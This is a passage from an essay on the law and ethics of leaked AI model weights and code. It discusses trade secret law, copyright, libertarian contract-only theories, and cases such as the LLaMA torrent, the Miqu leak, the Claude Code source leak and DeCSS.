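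Lin, of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, dismissed the suit again on 15 June, this time for good. She wrote in the *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Without Leave to Amend* that asking candidates about their previous work is a routine part of hiring and doesn't by itself suggest that the employer wanted to hear secrets. A supporter of the accomplice argument would largely agree.

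xAI also alleged that the first page of Li's slides carried the words "confidential material", so the interviewers should have known what they were hearing. Lin found several innocent explanations. Li might have used the slides only as notes. The interviewers might have thought the label referred to his agreement with OpenAI to keep the recruitment private. Even if they took it to mean xAI's information, they might not have realised that it was a trade secret and not merely sensitive. She contrasted this with an earlier case, in which a company allegedly received a report that bore the name of its competitor Genentech and the words "Internal Only", along with a warning not to show it to others.

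Lin added that OpenAI would not have been liable even if it had known, because xAI alleged only that OpenAI had passively received the information. On her reading, a company is liable only if it acts to acquire a secret, discloses it or uses it. The statute does cover a company that knowingly uses a stolen secret, so the statute goes further than the accomplice argument.

Lin was deciding whether xAI's allegations would support a legal claim if true, so her ruling doesn't establish what Li told OpenAI. xAI filed a notice of appeal in July. Hours later, OpenAI asked the court to make xAI pay more than $1 million of OpenAI's legal costs, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*. Apple had filed its own trade secret suit against OpenAI four days earlier. In August, xAI told the appeals court that Lin had set "an impossibly high bar" and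 given bad actors a roadmap for avoiding liability, according to MLex's *xAI asks US appeals court to reverse dismissal of trade secret case* (2026).

xAI's worry is reasonable for training methods, because a firm that wants a competitor's secrets can let an engineer talk about her work and later say it didn't notice them. This is much harder with weights. A firm that finds a competitor's complete model on its servers can hardly say that it mistook the file for the new engineer's experience. If the firm then runs the model, it has done more than passively receive it.

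The developer may still struggle to prove that a rival used its weights. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* asks how xAI could have shown that a particular stolen file had shaped OpenAI's models. An exact copy of a weight file would be easy to recognise if a court let experts inspect the rival's machines. But the rival may have trained the weights further or used the stolen model to write training examples for its own model, and from outside, the developer can see only the answers the rival's model gives.

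### The buyer of a stolen watch

Suppose a thief steals Ann's watch and sells it to a jeweller for $500. Rothbard says the jeweller must return it, even if he didn't know it was stolen, and try to get his $500 back from the thief. Ann still owns the watch, so it also doesn't matter how many people had it in between or how long ago the theft was.

Kinsella doesn't apply this rule to information, so on his view a rival that knowingly buys stolen weights from a broker is better off than the innocent jeweller.

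The jeweller has to return Ann's watch because it is her property and she can't wear it while he has it, not to punish him. The developer can still use its weights, and it would gain nothing if the rival sent it a copy. It wants the rival to no longer have one. The rule about the watch would require this only if the weights are the developer's property, so the comparison can't show that they are.

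The rule applies to a drive that the employee took from the developer, even if the drive has passed through three brokers over a year. A rival that plugs it in to copy the file also uses the developer's property without consent. If the rival instead downloads the same file from the broker's server, it never touches the developer's property, so a rival that wanted to avoid the rule would ask for a download.

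Supporters of the contract-only account can correctly say that property boundaries often have this effect. A person may photograph a garden from the pavement, for example, but trespasses by stepping just inside the gate to take the same picture. But the developer is complaining that a competitor has its model, not that it lost a drive that might be worth $200, and the account doesn't address that complaint when the rival chooses the download.

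### Ordering the rival not to use the weights

A court that learns of a planned leak can forbid the rival to take part, just as the police can stop a getaway driver on the way to the bank. Once the rival has the file, an order against using it is harder to justify. Accomplice liability explains why the rival should pay for the harm, but it doesn't explain why a court may forbid the rival to use the file. A court makes a getaway driver hand over his share of the money because the money belongs to the bank. When Kinsella says that a court may stop the rival from using the secret, he seems to treat the secret as if it belonged to the company.

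He could defend the order as a way of undoing the wrong, like making the burglar destroy his photographs of Ann's letters. Anyone who paid the burglar to take the photographs should have to destroy his copies too, and a court can likewise make a rival that commissioned a leak delete the weights. The rival would never have arrived at the same weights by itself, so deleting them puts it where it would have been without the leak.

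Whether an order to delete the weights treats the developer as their owner depends on whom the order binds and when it ends. Suppose the rival has already sold a copy to another firm, which knew about the leak but took no part in it. An owner could demand that this firm delete the weights too, but an order that only undoes the rival's wrong binds only the rival, who may also have to pay for the harm the sale caused. Such an order should also end if the weights later become public through no fault of the rival's, since the rival could then download them anyway, whereas an owner would still be entitled to object.

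The right remedy is less clear if the rival has used the stolen weights to build something new. Suppose the stolen model wrote a tenth of the training examples for the rival's next model, and this saved the rival six months. Deleting the new model would also destroy a great deal of honest work, while keeping it off the market for six months would remove the advantage and preserve that work.

English judges were making orders against people who received secrets long before anyone had worked out a theory to justify them. A history of trade secret injunctions by the law firm FisherBroyles (2026) includes *Morison v. Moat* (1851), in which a court stopped a man from using a medicine recipe he had learned from his father, who had broken a promise not to reveal it. The judge remarked that courts had variously based such orders on property, contract and confidence, and suggested that the result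 might have been different for someone who had bought the recipe without knowing about the promise. Ownership doesn't explain that exception, since an innocent buyer of a stolen watch has to return it. The son was liable without having bribed anyone or planned a break-in, so the court went further than the accomplice argument can.

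## People who download weights after a leak

The downloader in the hypothetical leak never promised the developer anything, and he did not break into its servers or pay anyone else to. He wrongs nobody on the contract-only account, even if he knows somebody stole the weights.

After the story of Jed's oil, Kinsella writes that someone who acquires knowledge may act on it, provided he didn't get it "illicitly" or by breaking a contract. This condition must concern what the acquirer himself did, because Kinsella says Jed's neighbours can act on what Cooter told them, even though it reached them through someone else's wrong. A downloader therefore doesn't fail the condition just because someone else stole the weights. If he guesses the password to the hacker's private server, he does get the file illicitly, but he trespasses against the hacker.

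### From reading about a model to hosting it

Some people only read about a leak. The source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, leaked in March 2026. *Inside Claude Code*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, then described several unreleased features, including an assistant that would run constantly in the background. Anthropic may well have wanted to keep these features from its rivals, but hardly anyone would say that each reader of the article wronged Anthropic.

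Someone who runs a leaked model gains far more than someone who only reads about it, because he can use a product that the developer sells. But he uses his own disk and electricity, and chips he has bought or rented, so he does nothing to the developer's property.

People who adapt leaked weights may end up with a model that the developer never made. In *miqu-1-103b-GGUF*, the Hugging Face user wolfram explains how to build one from Miqu, the Mistral model that leaked in January 2024. Miqu has 70 billion weights in 80 layers, which process a request one after another. To make the larger model, wolfram stacked copies of layers 1 to 40, 21 to 60 and 41 to 80, which gave it 120 layers and 103 billion weights, all copied from Miqu.

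If Mistral owned its weights, it would presumably own these copies too. Its claim would be less clear if someone averaged Miqu with another model, so that a weight of 0.8 in one and 0.4 in the other became 0.6. The new file might contain none of Mistral's numbers, though nobody could have made it without them. On the contract-only account, the question of where the developer's ownership stops doesn't arise, because the developer never owned the weights.

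Others sell access to leaked weights or to models made from them. Featherless AI, a site that charges people to run models, lists *Midnight Miqu 70B v1.5*, a model descended from Miqu, although it describes the model as for personal use only. Kinsella thinks strangers may sell copies of a file as freely as they may use it.

A seller who hides where a model came from may commit a different wrong, fraud against customers. Kinsella imagines a failing hamburger chain that takes the name of a more popular one, RothbardBurgers. In Kinsella's view, a customer who wanted a real RothbardBurger and got a worse burger can complain of fraud, but the popular chain can't. By the same reasoning, a company that passed off Miqu as its own work might defraud customers who cared who had trained it, but it wouldn't wrong Mistral.

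Hosting does the most to spread a file, but on BitTorrent it is hard to separate from downloading, because the software sends pieces of the file to other users while it downloads the rest. If one person starts with the file and 1,000 others download it, those 1,001 people must send 1,000 copies between them, an average of about one each. So anyone who thinks hosting wrongs the developer but downloading doesn't must still condemn most people who use a torrent in the ordinary way.

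Under the contract-only account, the developer may still have a claim against a site that hosts the leaker's own upload. An employee who promised not to reveal the weights arguably breaks that promise again each time another person downloads them from her page. Once the developer has told the site about this, the site is knowingly helping her break her promise, which makes it an accomplice if a breach of contract can have accomplices. But a stranger who downloads the file and uploads it again isn't breaking a promise, so a site that hosts his copy isn't helping anyone break one. The developer could therefore demand the removal of the leaker's upload but not of the copies, so the claim would be of little use.

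### Whether it matters what the downloader knows

If nobody owns the weights, a downloader doesn't need an excuse, even if they know about the leak. Many people would be easier on a downloader who thought the developer had released the weights on purpose, because knowledge often removes an excuse. But the jeweller who bought Ann's stolen watch had to return it whether or not he knew about the theft, because it was still hers.

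Privacy is a harder case for the contract-only account. Suppose a hacker takes intimate photographs from a woman's phone and posts them online. A man who knows this downloads them and looks at them. He made no promise to her and used nothing she owned, so on the contract-only account he doesn't wrong her. But she surely has a complaint against him as well as the hacker, and this is a good reason to doubt Rothbard's claim that nobody has a right to privacy.

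The example of the photographs shows that people can have duties about information without having agreed to them. It doesn't follow that the downloader has such a duty to a developer. The woman objects to a stranger looking at her body without her consent, whereas the developer has lost revenue and a lead over its competitors. A libertarian could accept a right to privacy and still think that the downloader of weights wrongs nobody, but would have to explain why a company's secrets don't deserve similar protection. It wouldn't be enough to say that the downloader made no promise and committed no trespass, since that was also true of the man with the photographs.

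### Encouraging leaks and adding to the loss

People who download leaked weights may encourage more leaks, just as a person who buys a stolen bicycle encourages more theft. Someone who leaks for attention gets it from the people who download the file and praise it. Suppose 100,000 downloads raise the chance of another $4 billion leak by one percentage point. The expected cost is $40 million, or $400 per download. Nobody knows the real figures, and one more download of an already popular file may make no difference, but the effect isn't obviously trivial.

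Downloading leaked weights may encourage more leaks, but the next one won't necessarily harm the same developer. Someone who buys a stolen bicycle wrongs its owner by keeping it. He also encourages more thefts, which gives cyclists in general a reason to disapprove of him. If the downloader isn't keeping anything that belongs to the developer, only the second objection applies to him. He may be acting irresponsibly towards AI companies and the people who depend on them, but that doesn't give the first developer a claim against him. It would be different if he had offered a reward for the next leak, because he would then be taking part in it.

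The developer can more plausibly complain about its own losses. Suppose 100,000 people cancel subscriptions that cost $20 a month and run the leaked model instead. The developer loses $24 million a year, and each of them is responsible for $240 of it. But if they had switched to one of the free models that DeepSeek and Alibaba publish, the developer would have lost the same amount and had no complaint. Because the loss is the same in both cases, it can't show that switching to the leaked model is worse. The developer has to show on other grounds that it has a right over that model. Many downloaders would never have paid for a subscription, so they cost the developer nothing.

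### A licence that travels with the file

Developers often attach conditions to weights they share. When Meta gave researchers access to its language model LLaMA in 2023, the licence ruled out commercial use. Suppose someone who never applied for access downloads a leaked copy and uses it in his business. Does he violate the licence?

Meta's licence doesn't settle whether the stranger wronged Meta. If Meta owned the weights, he needed its permission to use them at all. He didn't have it, so he would wrong Meta even if he used the model only for research, as the licence allowed. If nobody owned the weights, he didn't need permission, and the licence's conditions bound only the people who had accepted them.

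Some defenders of intellectual property seem to think a contract can bind people who were not party to it. C4SIF (2025) reports that Leonard Peikoff, a philosopher and Ayn Rand's heir, thinks the original contract of sale determines whether someone who buys a used book, or reads one in a library, violates the author's copyright. A library reader could then violate terms she had never seen. This makes sense only if the author already had a right against her, which the contract of sale left in place.

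A stranger can accept a licence himself, for example by clicking a button to agree before he downloads the file. He has then made a promise and can wrong someone by breaking it. Reading a warning on a web page doesn't amount to making a promise. *sophosympatheia Midnight Miqu 70B v1.5 GGUF*, a Hugging Face page for a version of the model that Featherless AI lists, carries a warning that models made from Miqu are suitable only for personal use and that anyone who downloads this one takes on the legal risk. The advice is useful, but a person who ignores it hasn't broken an agreement with Mistral.

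### Meta and the LLaMA torrent

In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a set of four models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights, and said it would approve researchers' access case by case. According to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, someone posted a link to the models on 4chan, an anonymous message board, on a Friday in early March. The files spread by BitTorrent, and one person proposed adding a torrent link to Meta's GitHub page.

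Meta didn't deny the leak. In Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, it said that some people had tried to get around its approval process, but that it still thought its approach to releasing models balanced openness with responsibility. If the leaker was an approved researcher, Meta had a claim against them for breaking the licence, but the people who got the files from the torrent had made no agreement with Meta. Vice's *People Used Facebook's Leaked AI to Create a 'Based' Chatbot* describes a researcher who used the leaked model to run a chatbot on Discord, which let others talk to LLaMA without downloading anything.

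Meta sent its complaints to websites. In a notice dated 20 March, Meta (2023) asked GitHub to remove a repository, or project folder, called llama-dl because it was hosting the model or helping people to download it. Meta claimed to hold the copyright "and/or" other exclusive rights in LLaMA and asked GitHub to take action against the account's owner. Its representative said that most of the repository's forks, or linked copies made by other users, infringed to the same extent. GitHub therefore applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories.

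GitHub restored the material after the user filed a counter-notice saying that it didn't qualify for copyright. Some months later, Plagiarism Today's *3 Count* found no sign that Meta had taken the matter further. Whether copyright covers weights is disputed, so Meta may have preferred not to test the point in court. It might also have decided that one repository was no longer worth a lawsuit, since the torrents were still available.

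Two US senators blamed Meta. In June, Hawley and Blumenthal (2023) wrote to its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to ask how the company had assessed the risks of releasing LLaMA and what it had done to prevent abuse. They put the word "leak" in quotation marks. *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2023) describes Meta's vetting of researchers as apparently minimal. The senators were worried about spam, fraud and malware, so they were complaining on behalf of the public. But if they were right about the vetting, Meta had done little to keep the weights secret.

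Meta soon stopped trying to restrict its models to approved researchers. It told the US Copyright Office that it had released Llama 2 and Llama 3 publicly under its own licences (Meta, 2024). By then the original LLaMA was out of date, and a secret copy of it would have been worth little.

### The argument over Miqu

Mistral reacted quite differently when a customer's employee leaked Miqu. Early tests suggested that the model came close to GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, on at least one benchmark, so Mistral had some reason to mind. But its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, responded by proposing an edit to the model's Hugging Face page, titled *Might consider attribution*. As VentureBeat noted, he didn't use the page to demand the model's removal.

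Users replied with jokes and congratulations, and some urged Mistral to release the full model now that a compressed version was public. One user was furious with them. He called Miqu stolen and pointed out that it was an early version, which Mistral might have had good reasons to hold back. He asked whether they would expect a car company to let anyone drive its prototypes, and complained that they were demanding more even though Mistral had let the model stay up.

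He was complaining about both the theft and the downloaders' demands. If Miqu was stolen property, everyone who downloaded it wronged Mistral, however politely they behaved. But his complaint about their demands doesn't depend on whether Miqu was stolen. A guest who eats a free dinner and then insists on another behaves badly even though he has stolen nothing, and people who had already benefited from the models Mistral gave away could be ungrateful in the same way.

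In another discussion, *Ethical issue(s)*, a user asked Hugging Face to remove Miqu unless its uploader explained where it came from. The user said this would show respect for Mistral's contributions to open models, and worried that leaks would discourage companies from sharing more of them. These are sensible reasons, but they concern gratitude and consequences, so a person could accept both and still deny that Mistral had a right to have the file removed.

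Several people replied that removal would be pointless because they had saved copies or would upload the model again. That shows that Hugging Face couldn't restore the secret, but not that these people were entitled to spread it, any more than looters can excuse themselves by saying that the shop is nearly empty. Another user said that Llama 2 would not exist without the leak of the first LLaMA. They gave no evidence, and Meta had talked about democratising access to AI before the leak. Even if the claim were true, a leak that has good results can still wrong somebody.

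wolfram added a more ambitious defence to the page for the 103-billion-weight model. Companies train language models on text and other data that people around the world have produced, mostly without asking them, so wolfram thinks it only fair that everyone should be able to use the results. This may embarrass a developer that trains on other people's books without permission and then claims copyright in its own model. Plagiarism Today mentions that critics found Meta's notice ironic for this reason.

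But it doesn't follow that the downloader may take the weights. If training wronged the writers, they have a complaint against the developer, and the downloader might not be one of them. A supporter of the contract-only account can't use wolfram's argument either, because on that account the writers didn't own the words they published, so training on those words wronged nobody. A developer can also consistently distinguish between text that people published and weights it kept secret.

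Miqu is a poor test of whether downloaders wrong a developer that objects. Mensch asked for credit on a page where he could have demanded the model's removal, which looks a lot like permission from the owner. The maker of Midnight Miqu wrote that Mistral had been "cool about it so far", which suggests that people who adapted the model paid attention to whether Mistral minded. "So far" was a sensible qualification, since an owner who tolerates something may later change its mind.

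wolfram's page is still online more than two years after the leak, though it recently recorded only 28 downloads in a month. It credits Mistral with the original model and urges readers to use the company's newer official ones.

### Claude Code and the 8,100 repositories

The Claude Code leak involved code, not weights, and nobody stole it. Claude Code is a program that lets Anthropic's models write and edit software on a user's computer. *Claude Code Leak*, from heise online, stresses that the leak exposed the software around the models, not how the models work.

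Anthropic released version 2.1.88 at the end of March 2026 through npm, a public registry from which programmers install software. By mistake, it included a source map, a debugging file of about 60 megabytes from which anyone could reconstruct the original code. The code ran to some 512,000 lines in 1,900 files. Chaofan Shou, an intern at a blockchain startup, noticed the file and posted about it on X. In a statement that appears in Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026), the company blamed human error and said there had been no security breach. According to Fortune (2026), the company had exposed the code of an early version in a similar way in February 2025.

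People who installed the package didn't trespass, because Anthropic had invited them to install it. But Axios reports that the map file also pointed to an archive of the full source on Anthropic's own cloud storage. Anyone who fetched the archive was using a machine that Anthropic controlled, and most of them must have realised that the company hadn't meant to let them in. On the contract-only account, Anthropic may therefore have a small complaint against those people and none against the many more who copied the same code from GitHub. This difference depends only on whose machine the code came from, although Anthropic's concern was who had it.

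Anthropic withdrew the package and sent GitHub a copyright notice. Ars Technica reports that the notice named one repository and nearly 100 of its forks. Like Meta, Anthropic also said in its notice that most of the other forks infringed to the same extent. GitHub again applied the notice to the whole network, which this time contained about 8,100 repositories. A notice that Anthropic (2025) sent the previous March had applied to 438.

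Many of the 8,100 repositories that GitHub removed contained nothing secret. The leaked copy seems to have been in the same fork network as a repository that Anthropic had published, and GitHub removed forks of both. PiunikaWeb (2026) describes one developer whose fork contained only a small edit to the public material. Another had copied only examples, documents and other published files. Boris Cherny, an engineer at Anthropic, said the company hadn't intended this and was working with GitHub to fix it. Anthropic soon reversed the excess removals.

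These developers had a stronger complaint than anyone else involved. Anthropic had let them copy the public repository and GitHub had let them store their copies, yet they lost access to their work because of a leak they had nothing to do with. A libertarian who rejects copyright would add that a threat of force lay behind the notice, since a host that ignores a valid one can lose its legal protection from lawsuits. But people who support copyright can also object to removing files that infringe nobody's rights. Anthropic soon corrected its mistake, which limited the harm but didn't eliminate it.

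Some programmers rewrote the code instead of reposting it. According to IBTimes UK's *'More Open Than OpenAI'*, a Korean developer, Sigrid Jin, used an AI tool to translate it into Python and published the result as Claw-Code, which tens of thousands of GitHub users bookmarked within hours. IBTimes UK calls this a clean-room rewrite, but that term normally means that the people writing the new program haven't seen the old one, which seems inconsistent with translating leaked code.

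Kinsella would see nothing wrong with Claw-Code in either case. He imagines a caveman, Galt-Magnon, who builds the first log cabin. His neighbours notice it and build cabins on their own land with their own logs. Kinsella thinks it absurd that Galt-Magnon could forbid this or charge them for it, because the neighbours own their land and logs. Anthropic could reply that it tried to keep its code private, while Galt-Magnon built his cabin in an open field. That is a real difference, but the neighbours would still own their land and logs if they had first heard about the cabin from a trespasser.

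Nobody could rewrite weights in this way, because reading the numbers wouldn't tell a programmer how to choose different ones that did the same job. But she could train a new model on the leaked model's answers, so a developer that managed to delete every copy of its weights might still face a competitor that had learned from them.

### Who the developers pursued

Meta and Anthropic sent their notices to GitHub, and neither company appears to have sued anyone just for downloading the files. The contract-only account would recommend this restraint, but the reason was probably cost rather than principle. A single notice reached 403 repositories in Meta's case and about 8,100 in Anthropic's. To sue people who had used a torrent, a company would have to identify them one at a time and then prove losses of perhaps a few hundred dollars each. American record companies did sue thousands of individual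 file-sharers in the 2000s, but they wanted to deter people from copying songs that the companies would keep selling for decades, whereas a model may be out of date within a year or two.

The notices made some copies harder to find, which may matter to a developer that wants to slow a leak, but they didn't restore secrecy. *Inside Claude Code* reports more than 40,000 forks before Anthropic's removals, and on 1 April IBTimes UK could still find the code online, including on a decentralised service that is hard to reach with a legal notice. Mistral asked for much less than Meta or Anthropic, and it got the credit it wanted, at least on wolfram's page.

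## What trade secret law adds to contract, and how it is defended

Trade secret law gives a developer whose weights are leaked or stolen claims against some people who had no contract with it and never accessed its computers. In the United States, the developer has a claim against a rival that buys weights it knows were stolen, but probably not against a person who downloads them after they have spread across the internet.

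### Duties without a promise

Under the United States Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021), information qualifies for protection only if it is valuable because it is secret, competitors cannot easily discover it by proper means, and its owner has taken reasonable measures to guard it.

Misappropriation is the legal wrong of acquiring, disclosing or using a trade secret improperly. Whether it has occurred depends on how someone got the secret and what they knew. Improper means of getting a secret include theft, bribery, misrepresentation, electronic espionage, and breaking a duty of secrecy or inducing someone else to break one. Working the secret out independently isn't improper, nor is reverse engineering a product, which means taking it apart to see how it works.

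Trade secret law adds fairly little to the duties of the employee in the hypothetical leak, because she had already promised secrecy. It adds more for the hacker, who had promised nothing but may not disclose or use the weights because he obtained them by improper means. This holds even if the developer neither owned nor rented the server he broke into. The law therefore avoids a problem with the contract-only account, on which a hacker who breaks into a cloud company's machines may wrong only the cloud company.

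Trade secret law goes furthest beyond contract in its treatment of people who knowingly receive a stolen or leaked secret. A person misappropriates a secret by acquiring it when they know, or have reason to know, that someone obtained it by improper means. Using or disclosing a secret is also misappropriation if the person knows it came through a thief or through someone who broke a duty of secrecy to its owner. A rival that knowingly buys leaked weights from a broker a year later breaks the law, even though Kinsella's accomplice argument doesn't cover it because it took no part in the leak. Asking no questions doesn't protect a buyer either. For example, a firm that buys a leading model's weights for $50,000 from an anonymous seller has reason to know that they were improperly obtained.

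Liability depends on what a person knew at the time of each use. Suppose a start-up buys weights from a broker who shows it a convincing forged licence. It does nothing unlawful at first, but if it keeps running the model after the developer writes to explain the theft, it misappropriates the secret. It then has a duty to stop, even though it never agreed to one. The rule is more lenient when the developer revealed the secret by accident. If the start-up had spent $3 million building a product before it could have known about the mistake, the statute's provision on accidents would not make it liable.

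Trade secret law would also have helped Mistral against the customer's employee who leaked Miqu. Mistral may have had no contract with him, but he misappropriated a trade secret by posting the file if he knew his employer had a duty to Mistral to keep the model secret and Mistral had taken reasonable care to protect it. The remedies also differ. The law blog Written Description (2018) explains that someone who sues for breach of contract can recover roughly what the bargain was worth, whereas the owner of a trade secret can also get an injunction to keep it secret.

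A hosting site is harder to sue, because a 1996 US statute protects websites from most claims over what their users post. The statute makes an exception for intellectual property law, but Congress specified that the 2016 act creating a federal right to sue over trade secrets does not count as an intellectual property law for the purposes of other statutes. This obstacle doesn't apply to copyright notices, which may be one reason Meta sent one to GitHub.

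The European Union's 2016 trade secrets directive applies to much the same people. A person may not use or disclose a secret if they knew, or should have known in the circumstances, that it came from someone who was using or disclosing it unlawfully. According to its preamble, the directive creates no exclusive right in the information, so European competitors also remain free to discover a secret for themselves.

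Trade secrets therefore fall between Ann's house, which everyone must stay out of, and Ben's debt, which only Ben owes. Strangers can have duties about a secret, but only if they obtained it improperly or had reason to know that somebody else did. A jeweller who unknowingly buys Ann's stolen watch has to give it back, but a firm that unknowingly buys a stolen secret may use it until it learns of the theft. The American Law Institute notes that even early judges who described secrets as property enforced the right only against people who had behaved improperly.

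US prosecutors have to prove more than a developer suing for misappropriation does. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2024), a thief commits the ordinary federal crime only if they know that the act will injure the secret's owner and benefit someone else. The United States Code's *§ 1831. Economic espionage*, which covers spying for foreign governments, expressly lists downloading, uploading and receiving a secret, but it applies only to people who intend or know that a foreign government or its agents will benefit. A hobbyist who runs a leaked model at home is unlikely to be prosecuted under either provision.

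### A secret that everyone can download

All of these rules apply only while the information is secret. A dispute about DVDs shows how quickly they can stop applying.

Film companies scrambled their DVDs with a system called CSS and licensed the keys to manufacturers, who agreed to keep the technology confidential. In October 1999 a program called DeCSS, which could unscramble the discs, appeared on the internet. Jon Johansen, a Norwegian, had apparently written it by reverse engineering software from a licensee called Xing, whose user licence forbade this. Andrew Bunner, who had no known connection with Johansen, put the program on his website. He said he wanted Linux users to be able to play DVDs.

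Lawyers for the film industry sent 66 letters to websites and internet providers in November, and about 25 of the sites came down. By the time the DVD Copy Control Association sued Bunner and many others on 27 December, it had found DeCSS, or links to it, on at least 118 web pages in 11 American states and 11 countries. The lawsuit made matters worse, because protesters responded by handing out disks at the courthouse, printing parts of the code on T-shirts and holding contests for the best ways to spread it. In January the trial judge ordered the defendants to stop posting the program. He reasoned that if publication on the internet ended a secret's protection, thieves would be encouraged to publish as quickly and widely as possible.

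Bunner appealed, arguing that the order violated his freedom of speech. The Supreme Court of California rejected this argument in *DVD Copy Control v. Bunner* (2003). The judges compared him to someone who buys property knowing that the seller got it dishonestly, and thought he should be in no better position than the person who took it. But they had assumed for the sake of argument that CSS was still a secret, and they sent the case back for a lower court to check.

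CSS, the DVD encryption system, was probably no longer a trade secret when Bunner posted DeCSS, a program for decrypting DVDs, according to the California Court of Appeal in *DVD Copy Control Association, Inc. v. Bunner* (2004). The association hadn't shown when he posted it or that CSS was still secret at that point. By the time it sued, anyone interested could get DeCSS, so an order against disclosure could no longer keep CSS secret. The court also denied that people become liable for repeating public information just because they know about its "unethical origins". Nearly everyone knows those origins in a widely reported case, so the general public could otherwise be liable for telling each other what they had read.

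The court was reviewing an early order on thin evidence, and it stressed that it was not making a final ruling on the facts. But under its reasoning, someone who downloads leaked weights from a popular torrent, weeks after the leak made the news, doesn't misappropriate a trade secret, even if he knows how they got there.

Posting a file on the internet doesn't always make it public in this sense. The court allowed that a post might be so obscure or short-lived that the people who could profit from the information never learn of it. If an employee posts weights on a little-known forum and thirty hobbyists download them before the forum removes the file, a court might find that the weights are still secret. A rival that later bought the file from one of the hobbyists could then be liable. Lemley (2008), in *The Surprising Virtues of Treating Trade Secrets as IP Rights*, mentions a Nevada statute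 that goes further and treats information as still secret if the owner gets it removed from the internet within a reasonable time. Under such a rule, a developer that reacts within hours might keep its rights even against people who had already saved a copy.

The trial judge was right to worry about rewarding publication. A rival that buys stolen weights from a hacker is liable, but if the hacker releases them to the whole world, hardly anyone who downloads them later is. The appeals court answered that the hacker himself would still be liable, citing an earlier ruling that a misappropriator can owe damages even for a secret that everyone else may now copy. But it also quoted a judge's concern that an anonymous or penniless defendant could destroy a valuable secret and leave "no one to hold liable". A developer that lost $4 billion because of a hacker with no assets would be in that position.

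The court quoted the American Law Institute's view that even after a secret becomes public, a judge may remove the head start a rival gained by getting it earlier. If a rival bought the weights in January and they became public in June, a judge could keep its product off the market for five months. After that, an order would only punish the rival or deter others, and the Institute thinks such orders are usually inappropriate because they reduce competition.

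### Publishing what somebody else obtained unlawfully

In the United States, freedom of speech may protect people who publish information someone else stole. The leading case, *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), began when an unknown person illegally recorded a phone call between a Pennsylvania teachers' union president and the union's chief negotiator. The president talked about going to school board members' homes and blowing off their front porches. The radio host Frederick Williams, who used the name Vopper, received a copy of the recording and played parts of it during a discussion of the teachers' new contract, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Bartnicki v. Vopper*.

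The Supreme Court held that the union officials couldn't win damages from the broadcasters, even though a statute forbade people to disclose recordings they knew were illegal. *Bartnicki v. Vopper*, a summary by the American free-speech organisation FIRE, gives the Court's two main reasons. The normal way to deter illegal recording is to punish whoever does it. The public's interest in an important matter also outweighed the officials' real interest in privacy.

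The first reason closely resembles the contract-only account, since it holds the original wrongdoer responsible and not those who later obtain the information. If the Court had relied on it alone, anyone might be free to publish stolen weights. But the second reason limits the ruling, and the Court expressly declined to extend the ruling to trade secrets. The California judges used this limit to distinguish Bunner's case. They accepted that computer code can be speech, but thought that DeCSS contained nothing about any public issue and that Bunner could argue about copy protection without posting the code.

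Their distinction works even better for weights. A newspaper that receives a leaked memo showing that a developer hid a failed safety test has a strong claim to publish it. A person who posts weights seldom has the same claim, because hardly anyone can learn anything from reading billions of numbers. Someone who posts them so that the public can test the model could instead run the tests and publish the results. The ruling also protects publication, so it doesn't help a company that obtains weights to sell access to a model.

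Some cases in between are harder, such as a leaked file of instructions that shows how a model treats certain customers. *Hacks, Leaks, and Data Dumps*, an article in the *Washington Law Review*, argues that the Court's opinion left its boundaries unclear and that dozens of newer disputes about hacked material depend on those boundaries. A journalist can't be sure how a court would treat a document that is both a trade secret and a matter of public concern.

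### Whether weights qualify

No US court appears to have decided a case about leaked weights. Ding took information about chips and software, and xAI sued OpenAI over code and training methods. In *Common Questions on AI and Trade Secrecy* (Written Description, 2025), Camilla Hrdy says only that weights can "potentially" be trade secrets, though she notes that AI companies already treat them that way.

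Weights fit the definition of a trade secret well if the developer has guarded them. They are valuable to competitors, who can't learn them through ordinary use of the model. A rival that trains its own model on another model's answers ends up with different weights. Hrdy notes that trade secret law doesn't require a human inventor, so it doesn't matter that an automatic process produced the weights.

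The developer's precautions are easier to dispute. Hrdy says courts give companies a lot of credit for passwords, security measures and terms of use, but that a company may lose protection if it lets people see a feature without a promise of confidentiality. A developer that keeps weights on its own servers and limits which employees can access them should have little trouble showing that it took precautions. One that sends the weights to hundreds of outsiders after barely checking who they are, as two senators suspected Meta had done with LLaMA, would have a weaker case even against the person who leaked them.

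If copyright covered weights, a developer would have claims against many more people. Copyright doesn't end when a work becomes public, and people can infringe it without knowing it. The downloader would break the law by copying the weights without permission, however many others had done the same.

It is still unsettled whether copyright covers model weights. According to the American Law Institute's summary of federal law, copyright protects original works of authorship but not any procedure, process, system or method of operation. Weights look rather like a method of operation, since they determine what a computer does with its inputs. They may also lack an author. In 2025 a federal appeals court in Washington held that a picture generated by a computer system had no copyright because copyright requires a human author.

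A developer can argue for copyright in its weights on the ground that its engineers chose the training data, the model's design and the training procedure, much as a photographer chooses a scene and lets the camera record it. It could also point out that copyright covers the machine code that a compiler produces automatically. But a compiler translates instructions that a person wrote, and nobody wrote an earlier version of the weights. The argument for copyright is therefore weaker than for ordinary software, though a court that gave enough credit to the engineers' choices could accept it.

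A legal ruling in the developer's favor wouldn't settle whether the downloader wrongs the developer. Kinsella would object to copyright in weights for the same reason he objects to copyright in novels. Trade secret law raises a similar question about what could justify duties that people never accepted.

### What is left after contract and trespass

In a 1998 article, the law professor Robert Bone argued that trade secret law has no convincing justification independent of other parts of the law, and he recommended protecting secrets mostly through contract. He returned to the question after about fifteen years of criticism, in *The (Still) Shaky Foundations of Trade Secret Law*, and remained sceptical.

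Bone's challenge is clearest once we set aside the cases that other rules already cover. Contract law covers the employee who breaks her agreement, trespass and computer crime law cover the hacker, and fraud covers the spy who pretends to be a customer. A rival that bribes an employee is liable for inducing her to break her contract. That leaves mostly the patient rival, who buys from a broker, and unusual cases such as the photographers who flew over DuPont's plant. Anyone who thinks these people do wrong has to explain why without appealing to a broken promise or a break-in.

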